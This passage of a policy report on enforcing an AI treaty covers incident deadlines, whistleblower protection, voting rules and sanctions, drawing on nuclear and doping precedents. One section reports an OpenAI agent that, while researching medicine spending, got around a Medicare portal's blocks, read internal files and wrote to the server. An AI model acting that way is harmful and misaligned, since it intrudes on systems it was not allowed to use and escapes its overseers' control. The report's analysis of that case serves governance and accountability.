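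| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The EU deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, and California's start when the incident is discovered. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may therefore never face a deadline.

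California defines a critical incident narrowly, as injuries or deaths from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state must also provide a channel for the public to report such incidents, but people who report have no right to an investigation.

### The Medicare portal

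In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. When the site refused some requests, the agent got around the blocks and read internal files. It also wrote a small test file to the server, according to an email from the company. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records.

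OpenAI discovered the breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it.

It did so by email, at 2.42 am, to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government gave parliament in November to trace what happened to the message. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The prime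 minister's office heard about the flaw the next day.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and complained about the delay and the public mailbox. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and giving notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

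At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded that the response "was not good enough" and that companies should warn victims even when they have incomplete information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, and it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

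If the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches had applied, Australia would have known by 16 August. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 26 August. Neither rule clearly covered the case, since the victim was outside Europe and nobody was hurt. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. That would have required a duty to review agents' logs on a fixed schedule, which is expensive. OpenAI told Australians that its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day.

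Reading a statistics portal would not violate any of the limits in the MIRI drafts. But a report of a banned training run could meet the same delays, and the recipient would have a stronger reason to keep it quiet because more would be at stake. A treaty should therefore require developers to send the report to their own government and the secretariat at the same time, through a contact point monitored around the clock.

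### Why a developer would confess

Suppose the company in State B discovers that its agents started a run that went over the limit. If it reports the run, the agency shuts the cluster for 18 days, which costs the company about $43 million at the rental price assumed earlier. If it says nothing, there is a one in five chance that somebody finds out and it loses the 18 days anyway. On money alone, reporting is worthwhile only if the penalty for hiding the run exceeds about $170 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Companies also worry about their reputations and employees who might talk, which is probably why some report anyway.

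Leniency can encourage developers to report their own violations at a lower cost than fines. American pilots and air traffic controllers who break a rule by accident can report it to NASA, which removes their names. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. NASA can't punish anyone, and the waiver excludes deliberate violations. An AI agency could copy both features for developers that accidentally exceed treaty limits.

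Under a treaty, a company that confesses would also be giving the agency evidence against its own government. If State B is responsible for what its companies do, its officials have a reason to press the company to stay silent. The treaty could reduce that pressure by having a run recorded as an incident rather than a breach if the company reports it within, say, 48 hours and the government stops it.

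Developers might also report one another. A report from an uninvolved rival, such as Amazon's about Anthropic, can serve commercial ends and often rests on hearsay, so the secretariat should treat it only as information to check. A report from a partner in the violation is better evidence. American and European competition authorities give immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses and supplies proof, which has made cartels harder to hold together. The same offer would suit three companies that had split a training run between three states to stay under the limit, since each would know that either of the others could report first.

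### What the AI draft offers whistleblowers

Deliberate violators won't report themselves, so the agency would depend on their staff to do it. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than any existing law in protecting these whistleblowers. It covers anyone who in good faith gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including concealed chips and falsified declarations. The table compares it with existing and proposed laws.

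| | Who is protected | Who may receive the report | Secrecy contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft | Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, with their families and close associates | The treaty's technical body, or any party | Void where they limit such reports |
| EU law | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | The employer, national authorities or the AI Office; the press in limited cases | No defence against a justified report |
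| California's AI law | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people in the company | Developers can't use them to block such reports |
| US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers | Employees can't sign the protection away |

The EU's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 through which people can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials. EU protection against retaliation has covered such reports since 2 August 2026. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the developer has done in response. A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act,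 would let workers who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and it went to committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Neither the draft nor California's law clearly protects someone who talks to an outside evaluator. The two former OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs for doing so would therefore have had a weaker claim than if they had gone to the attorney general. If embedded evaluators become a main source of evidence, a treaty should name them as lawful recipients of whistleblower reports.

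The draft forbids dismissal, prosecution, visa cancellation and violence against whistleblowers, and makes mistreating them a separate violation. It also promises them and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear safeguards rules don't protect informants from their own governments, and that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need a supplement to cover AI whistleblowers. They see an encouraging precedent in the Cold War, when American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. They leave out payment for whistleblowers, which governments might see as paying their citizens to defect.

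These promises are limited because a whistleblower's report does not oblige anyone to act, and an inspection still needs the executive council's consent. EU law is more demanding. A national authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up, and tell the whistleblower the result within three months, or six in justified cases.

The second gap is more dangerous. The draft requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but this conflicts with the clause on sharing everything with the United States and China. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a secret training run, the report might reach the ministry that ordered it. Because few people know about a secret run, anonymity would help only if nothing in the report showed who could have written it. The draft should exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing clause and let both governments see only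 what the secretariat has confirmed by other means.

### What the anti-doping agency could not do

In 2010 Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) about doping that his employer was helping to conceal. He sent hundreds of messages. WADA had no power to investigate, and its rules left that to national agencies and sports federations, so passing on his evidence would have meant sending it to the people he accused. A WADA investigator eventually put Stepanov and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, in touch with a German journalist, and a television documentary broadcast their evidence in December 2014.

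WADA's power to open its own investigations took effect the following month. By November 2015, a commission it appointed had confirmed much of the story. The investigation took less than a year, after a wait of more than four years.

Investigators could check part of the next disclosure against physical evidence. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow testing laboratory, fled to the United States and said in May 2016 that Russian officials had swapped athletes' urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics. The sealed bottles were stored in Switzerland. Investigators found scratches inside the caps, which supported his claim that somebody had opened them.

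In 2017 another source gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database. When Russia handed over the official version in January 2019, WADA's experts compared the two and found that someone had deleted results and planted messages that seemed to incriminate Rodchenkov. Without the 2017 copy, they would have had much less evidence of the tampering. WADA imposed a four-year ban on Russia, which a sports court halved.

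An AI agency would need the power to start an inquiry without permission from the accused state or its regulators, which the World Anti-Doping Agency lacked in 2010. It would also need evidence stored out of that state's reach. Data centres could send an encrypted copy of their logs each day to an archive abroad, which inspectors could open only when investigating a case.

A good tip makes such records much easier to search. Without one, the agency would need about 155 random reruns to be 95 per cent sure of catching a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in a month's register. If an engineer named the right day, the run's 14 hours would make up 58 per cent of that day's work, and on the same assumptions four reruns would give a 97 per cent chance of catching it. A mistaken or malicious tip would waste four reruns and barely disturb the operator.

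### Customers' complaints and experts' alerts

The AI Act has two further routes for people outside government. One lets a company that builds its product on another developer's model complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the Act. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and why the company thinks the developer broke them. These companies might well notice that a model has changed or that its documentation is wrong, but they would know little about how much computing went into the model. They also depend on the supplier they would be accusing.

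The second route is through a scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the test for systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. After an alert, the Commission may question the developer, evaluate the model or classify it as posing systemic risk. The Act does not require the Commission to take any of these steps, and it sets no deadline for answering a customer's complaint.

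The panel's alert would be a better trigger than the customer's complaint, because the experts have no sales at stake and several of them have to agree. A treaty could require the secretariat to open an inquiry within 48 hours of an alert. The experts would need to disclose their past employers and shareholdings, like the agency's own staff.

### Secrets laws and reprisals

The draft voids contracts that forbid disclosure, but governments protect their own secrets by statute, and EU whistleblower law does not change the protection of classified information. The draft counts prosecution as retaliation, so a state that jailed an engineer for reporting a secret training run would be in breach. But that state's courts would apply its own secrets act, and the military would probably classify the most worrying training runs.

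Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet weapons programme, revealed in 1992 that Moscow had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Russia, which signed the Chemical Weapons Convention months later, arrested him and tried him in secret before dropping the case in 1994. The convention's members added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals only in 2019, after the poisoning of a former spy in England.

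Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, proposed that, for nuclear disarmament, each state pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international body. An AI treaty could require every member to have a law that makes reporting through the agency's channel a complete defence to a charge of disclosing secrets, and could bar states from joining until they have one. Military establishments would resist this, but they might accept it more readily if the defence covered only the facts the treaty regulates, such as the number of chips and the size of a training run, and not the model's purpose.

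Asylum helps only people who can get out, and even they aren't always safe. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear plant. An Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where others seized him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Relatives left behind are easier for a government to reach. If an engineer's parents live in State B, the agency could offer her little except secrecy, and it would do better to accept her report without ever learning her name.

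The Aarhus Convention bars anonymous complaints but lets its compliance committee hide a complainant's identity from every government. It also forbids governments to punish people for using it. Since 2022 it has had a special rapporteur who can demand that a government stop harassing somebody. According to Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, the parties created the post because of worrying reports to the committee. They cite the killing of two Romanian forest rangers who were responding to illegal logging as an example of the danger. But after Belarus dissolved an environmental group, the parties censured it in 2021, and it left the convention the next year. An AI treaty could lose a member in the same way, and with it the agency's access to that country's data centres.

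### False reports

Offering asylum also gives people a reason to make false reports. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. American officials, who relied mainly on German summaries of what he said, used his story in their case for war in 2003. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

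In February 2003, UN inspectors visited the site he had described and found a wall where he had said trucks drove in and out. The United States had presented his claim to the Security Council days earlier, so the visit came too late to matter. An agency should therefore test a report before any government can use it in public. It should also offer asylum based on the danger a person faces, whether or not the report proves useful.

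State B could also plant a false report itself, to send inspectors to an empty warehouse or discredit the channel. Planted reports would do little harm if the agency first checked them as it would check governments' intelligence. They would do much more harm if each one counted toward the draft's annual cap on inspections, so the agency should count only inspections that a government has requested.

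### Whether governments would allow it

A new party to the Aarhus Convention may refuse public complaints for up to four years, and governments that accept them sometimes object to the results. In November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on the United Kingdom's compliance, weeks after the convention's compliance committee had published a finding on Brexit legislation. The Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) attributes the delay to parties having too little time to study complex findings. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg reply that the same timetable had applied to the previous six meetings. They also report that Britain warned of "constitutional upheaval". Governments can also slow the committee by not paying for it, because the parties decided to keep contributions voluntary even though the secretariat told the meeting that it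 had only about $20,000 available for 2026.

The United States and China are not parties to the convention. Neither has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, although more than 110 other states have. Neither is likely to let a foreign campaign group or one of its own engineers start noncompliance proceedings against it over AI.

The United States has accepted a weaker procedure under a side agreement to the 1994 North American trade deal, and now under its successor. Any person or organisation in the United States, Canada or Mexico may assert that one of the three governments is failing to enforce its environmental laws. People have filed more than 100 submissions. The secretariat in Montreal decides whether a submission deserves a response from the government and then whether to recommend a full investigation. The investigation can go ahead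 only if two of the three governments agree, and it results in a published record of facts with no finding of breach.

An AI treaty could adapt this for whistleblowers and let anyone report. The secretariat would have to acknowledge a report within a day, run the inexpensive checks within a week and, if it dropped the matter, give its reasons to an independent panel. The panel could order the secretariat to look again. Any resulting allegation against a government would come from the secretariat, not a private person, and would rest on evidence the secretariat had checked itself. Whistleblowers would lose control of their cases as soon as they reported, but many would probably prefer that, given what happened to Mirzayanov and Vanunu.

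## The votes between a trigger and the Security Council

An engineer's report about the building in State B may convince the secretariat, but in most designs the inspectors can't set out until a council of governments has voted. Much then depends on what happens if governments do nothing. Under an approval rule, a case goes ahead only if governments vote to start it, while under a blocking rule it goes ahead unless they vote to stop it.

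An approval rule can end a case early. On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Five weeks later Western governments asked the 47-member Human Rights Council to debate the report. The Council rejected the request by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

### Five rules for one suspicion

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a blocking rule for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless the 41-member executive council votes to cancel them. Cancelling one takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the total, within 12 hours, and the council must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Because the threshold counts all members, the inspection goes ahead if 11 of them do not vote.

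Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 council members must vote for an inspection, so 22 members can prevent one by abstaining. The accused state may vote too. During the negotiations, the United States favoured a simple majority and China wanted two-thirds, and they settled on 30. Once inspectors are in the country, they send the council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it.

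The IAEA's Board makes findings by a majority of the members present and voting, so abstentions don't count. When it found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, 12 of the 22 votes cast would have been enough.

Article X of the September 2025 AI draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a majority of the 15-member council, or eight members, to approve a challenge inspection. Other decisions may need fewer votes. Article III sets a quorum of ten and tells members to seek consensus for 24 hours, after which a majority of those present and voting decides. If this rule covers findings of breach, six members could find State B in breach, although it takes eight to approve inspecting the building. The drafters probably didn't intend this.

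The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus in a council that starts with only the United States and China.

The table applies each rule to two real votes, scaled to the size of the council. The June 2025 vote on Iran stands in for a case against an ordinary state, and the Human Rights Council's vote on Xinjiang stands in for a case against China.

| Rule | Votes needed | Members split as over Iran | Members split as over China |
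|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | About 4 to stop it; goes ahead | About 17 to stop it; goes ahead |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 to start an inspection | About 28; fails | About 18; fails |
| IAEA Board | More for a finding than against, among 35 | 19 to 3; passes | About 13 to 14; fails |
| September 2025 AI draft | 8 of 15 to start an inspection | About 8; just passes | About 5; fails |
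| November 2025 AI draft | Both members to start an inspection | China against; fails | China against; fails |

Governments might vote differently if the question or the rule were different, so the table shows only how much the rule matters. The support that was more than enough for a finding against Iran would have fallen two votes short of approving a test-ban inspection. The case against China goes ahead only under the blocking rule.

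No vote on the United States offers as clear a comparison, partly because its accusers tend to give up before a vote. In June 2020, after a police officer killed George Floyd, African governments circulated a draft asking the Human Rights Council for an international inquiry into American policing. They dropped that request even though the United States had left the council two years earlier and could not have voted against it. The council then adopted a milder resolution by consensus.

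Under the September draft, the result would depend on the ten elected members. If the United States is accused and Britain and France won't vote for an inspection, the accuser needs six elected members even with votes from China and Russia. If China is accused and Russia sides with it, the accuser needs the three Western permanent members and five elected members. In 2022, all ten elected members of the Security Council abstained on Russia's biological weapons complaint. Ten abstentions in the AI council would defeat any request.

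The chemical rule is also the fastest in the running example. State B's cluster would perform 8.6×10^23 FLOP in the 12 hours the rule allows for a blocking vote, slightly less than the banned amount, but inspectors would reach the building much later. The cluster would perform 1.7×10^24 FLOP during the September draft's day of consensus-seeking and 6.9×10^24 in the test-ban treaty's 96 hours. The IAEA's Board normally meets five times a year, about every 73 days, so a 58-day run could start and finish without a Board meeting unless someone called a special one.

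A blocking rule makes a malicious request almost as easy to carry through as an honest one, so a treaty that uses it depends more on managed access and on penalties for abuse. The rule is also untested, because no member has yet requested a challenge inspection. An accused state can also still refuse entry. An American law of 1998 lets the president deny a challenge inspection of any site in the United States if it might threaten national security. That would breach the convention, but the refusal would at least be public and attributable to one government, whereas no single government is responsible when 22 abstentions block an inspection.

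### Why governments want to keep the vote

In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins defends voting by governments. An international commission had proposed in 2009 that the IAEA stick to technical criteria and leave politics to the Security Council. Jenkins replies that the IAEA Board's main question has always been whether a case matters for international peace and security, which calls for political judgement. He points out that members have accepted evidence short of proof, or even grounds for suspicion, which a body bound by strict criteria might have found insufficient.

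Jenkins also opposes a precise definition of noncompliance, because a majority could use it to excuse a dangerous case that fell just outside the wording. He would not let the Director General make findings either. He thinks Iran would probably have escaped a finding in 2005 if the decision had been ElBaradei's, though a Director General might be more neutral than governments.

This kind of discretion helped in Libya's case. The Board reported Libya's secret weapons programme to the Security Council for information only, and the Council's president then welcomed Libya's cooperation. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the United States lifted the sanctions law that applied to Libya, and by 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council. That outcome would encourage a government that is considering confessing to a banned training run.

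A vote needs voters who can be fair without harming their own interests, and Jenkins's examples all involve states without great influence over the whole Board. Voting also takes time. Voters can decide whether to make a finding of noncompliance after the building has been sealed, but the decision to look inside can't wait.

### A council of two

Every case under the November draft reaches the same two votes, whoever triggers it. A suspected site in China could come before the council through another government's complaint, the information division's analysis, a meter showing that a run had passed 10^24 FLOP, or an engineer's report. China could then block an inspection by withholding its agreement, and the United States could do the same for a site in Texas. Each could also block a finding against itself, and each may veto decisions by the technical staff, apparently including an order to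 pause a dangerous training run.

Under this rule, either of the two governments can protect another country from inspection. If State B is close to neither, they may agree to inspect it within hours. If it is an American ally, Washington can prevent the inspection by not agreeing to it. Scher and colleagues expect to add members to the council, but each new member will also have a veto as long as the council needs consensus.

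Consensus has the opposite effect on declared training. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can't start without written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Negotiators could apply the same principle to hidden work by making permission to operate any large cluster expire every month unless both governments renewed it. China would then have to satisfy American doubts about an undeclared building or lose the use of its declared ones. But either country could idle the other's data centres without producing any evidence, so the first serious quarrel might end the treaty.

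Treaties between two countries have usually avoided voting. Under the 1987 missile treaty, each side could inspect the other's listed sites, up to an annual quota, without approval from a joint body. An AI agreement between the United States and China could likewise give each country the right to a few inspections a year, including some at undeclared sites. Excluding the accused country from a vote would have the same effect, because only the accuser would be left to decide.

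Scher and colleagues rely on US and Chinese intelligence services, rather than the council, to catch violations by either superpower. If those services reveal a violation and the council is deadlocked, the draft still allows trade restrictions and, as a last resort, Protective Actions such as air strikes, without a prior vote. A suspected superpower could therefore use the council's procedures to keep inspectors out, but not to prevent a strike. The council's later review of a strike needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

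### The snapback on Iran

Any permanent member can veto sanctions in the Security Council, so a vote there has the same problem as one in a council of two. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief. Resolution 2231 suspended UN sanctions on Iran. If any participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single permanent member could bring the sanctions back and no other member could prevent it.

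The United States tried first, in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected its claim that it was still a participant, and the Council's president took no action.

France, Germany and Britain, whose right to act was much clearer, gave notice on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the provision was due to expire. On 19 September, only four of the 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline by six months also got four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

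Russia and China say the snapback never took effect. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia's representative argued that the European governments had forfeited the right to trigger it by breaking the deal, and he and his Chinese colleague blamed the American withdrawal for the crisis, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. They also say the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 expired. Their complaint about American conduct has some political force, but Resolution 2231 gave the right to any participant, whether or not it had kept the deal. No court or panel had authority to settle the argument within the 30 days.

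Sanctions need a committee to run them and experts to report evasion, and both require fresh agreement in the Council. By mid-September 2026 members had not agreed on a chair for the Iran committee, so it could not do any work. China and Russia rejected all eight experts that UN staff had proposed, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft to renew the expert panel, although 11 members had voted for it. Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions still bound every UN member.

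The IAEA's latest referral of Iran met the same deadlock. The Board voted on 9 September to send the case to the Council, and a day later Russia and China were opposing an attempt to revive the sanctions committee that would have dealt with it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

The same thing happened in trade law. Until 1995, a government that lost a trade case could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body still required consensus, and the United States blocked appointments. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. Since then, a losing government has been able to stall a ruling by appealing it, because the appeal can't be heard.

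An AI treaty with automatic consequences would therefore also need a way to keep posts filled automatically when members can't agree on appointments. It could let inspectors, judges and committee chairs stay in office until members agreed on successors, or fill vacancies by lot from a list that members approved when they joined.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, wanted the Security Council to adopt a binding resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, before anybody knew which states it would affect. The resolution would name no country. It would require any state found in noncompliance by the IAEA to suspend uranium enrichment, reprocessing and similar work if the state didn't cooperate fully in correcting the problem. A companion resolution would treat a state's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation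 Treaty after such a finding as a threat to international peace, and oblige the state to give up the nuclear equipment it had received as a member.

Goldschmidt's scheme differs from the snapback in who starts it. France, Germany and Britain needed only to assert that Iran had failed to meet its commitments, whereas Goldschmidt's resolution would apply only after the agency had found noncompliance. It would also impose a new duty on the accused state, while a snapback can only restore sanctions that the Council has already agreed and suspended.

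An AI treaty might order any state found in breach to stop all training above 10^22 FLOP until inspectors were satisfied. If the finding came on the day State B's run started and B obeyed, the run would stop almost at once. Under a snapback with 30 days' notice, the run could continue until it reached 5.2×10^25 FLOP, more than half of its 58-day total.

Everything would then depend on the finding, and whoever makes it would come under more pressure. Goldschmidt also proposed that the Board treat any report about a single state as a report of noncompliance unless the Director General stated otherwise. He expected critics to raise a similar problem, that staff would then hide serious breaches in their annual summary. He thought the risk very low because staff would not dare to cover up something that might later prove to be a sign of undeclared nuclear activities. The agency's record makes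 this less reassuring. Its staff didn't conceal the facts about Iran, but since 2003 they have avoided the word "non-compliance", which has legal consequences, in their reports.

The Council has never adopted his resolutions. Later in 2009, in Resolution 1887, it promised to address any withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty without delay, which left each case to a new vote. In 2013 it went further and decided that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its commitment to give up chemical weapons. Investigators appointed by the UN and the chemical weapons agency later concluded that Syrian forces had used chlorine as a weapon, but Russia and China vetoed the sanctions that Western members proposed in February 2017. A standing resolution must therefore specify the consequence itself, because a permanent member can veto measures that the Council has only promised to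 impose.

### What the United States and China might accept

The permanent members agreed to the snapback in 2015 because it applied only to Iran. An AI version that covered every country would need the United States and China, the two governments it would most likely affect, to vote for it or at least abstain. The United States has told the Council that it rejects international control of superintelligence, and China insisted on a higher voting threshold for sending test-ban inspectors into a country. In 1984 the United States proposed a draft chemical weapons treaty that would have allowed inspections almost anywhere without a right of refusal, but by 1991 it was asking for limits to protect its own secrets.

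The Council has also done little of the legal preparation. Before it can impose binding measures, it must determine under Article 39 of the Charter that there is a threat to the peace. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, finds that the question of how AI bears on this determination remains underdeveloped, and that the permanent members lack the consensus even for a new agenda item or subsidiary body on AI. The Stimson Center, a research organisation, reports that UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

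Goldschmidt's design would win support most easily in its least fair form, with the council of two proposed by Scher and colleagues making the findings. The United States and China could then vote for a standing resolution without risk, because neither could be found in breach without its own consent. Other countries would take on obligations that didn't bind the two largest developers. Many accepted a similar inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in return they got a promise of disarmament and help with civilian nuclear power.

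A bilateral snapback outside the UN seems more plausible. The United States could suspend some of its controls on chip exports to China, and China could suspend some of its controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Both sets of controls would return 30 days after either government gave notice of a breach, unless both governments agreed to keep them suspended. Neither would give up much, since each can already restore its own controls at any time. The arrangement would make the penalty for cheating clear and give the accused government 30 days to offer inspectors access.

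A government that wanted to help its own industry would be tempted to misuse such a mechanism, because it could cut off a competitor's chips just by alleging a breach. A neutral panel could first confirm that the allegation had some basis, which would take a few days and would not give the accused government a veto.

### What a case can achieve without the Council

Neither draft AI treaty makes the Security Council the only source of consequences. The commentary in *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions the Security Council only as a body to which the executive council's recommendations "may be" taken. Members of other treaties have done a lot without the Security Council.

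A case can still be publicised after a veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days whenever a permanent member uses its veto, so if the United States or China vetoed action against itself, it would have to defend that veto in front of every other government. The Assembly can recommend sanctions but can't order them.

Members can also take away a state's rights under the treaty. In April 2021, four years after the vetoes over Syria, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the treaty's agency. The decision needed a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no state could veto it. The penalty was mild for the offence, since Syria lost some status but its government stayed in power with Russian help.

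Trade measures cost a rule-breaking country more. A committee under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, can recommend that all members stop trading in protected species with a country that breaks the rules. In November 2022 it gave Mexico until the end of February to produce an adequate plan for protecting the vaquita, a small porpoise that drowns in illegal fishing nets. The committee left the secretariat to judge the plan. The secretariat found it inadequate and in March 2023 told members to suspend commercial trade in protected species with Mexico. Mexico submitted a better plan, and the suspension ended within three weeks. This is close to Goldschmidt's idea, with a trade treaty's committee in place of the Security Council, and it worked because exporters of crocodile leather and cactus stood to lose sales immediately.

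An AI treaty could do the same with chips, because a handful of governments control most of the supply. The United States is home to Nvidia, Taiwan manufactures most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the treaty obliged exporting members to stop sales after a finding, State B would lose access to new chips without a Security Council vote. An embargo could not stop the run in progress, since B's existing 50,000 chips would keep working. But it would put the next cluster at risk, and B's companies would know that before they started the run.

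Such an embargo would hurt China less, because American controls already keep the best chips from it and its own manufacturers are growing. It would hardly affect the United States, because Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American protection and would be very unlikely to cut off Nvidia. Other governments could restrict sales of an American developer's models, and the European Union's market is large enough for this to matter, though Washington could retaliate with tariffs.

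Groups of states can also take over monitoring. When Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on North Korea in March 2024, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team to report on sanctions evasion. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that France said in September it would study how to enforce the Iranian sanctions, and that it might form a similar team with Germany, Britain and the United States. Such a team needs nobody's consent, but Russia and China have no part in it and can dismiss its reports as the work of their opponents. If an AI agency had already published what its inspectors saw, or that B had refused to admit them, member governments would have a less partisan basis for their own sanctions.
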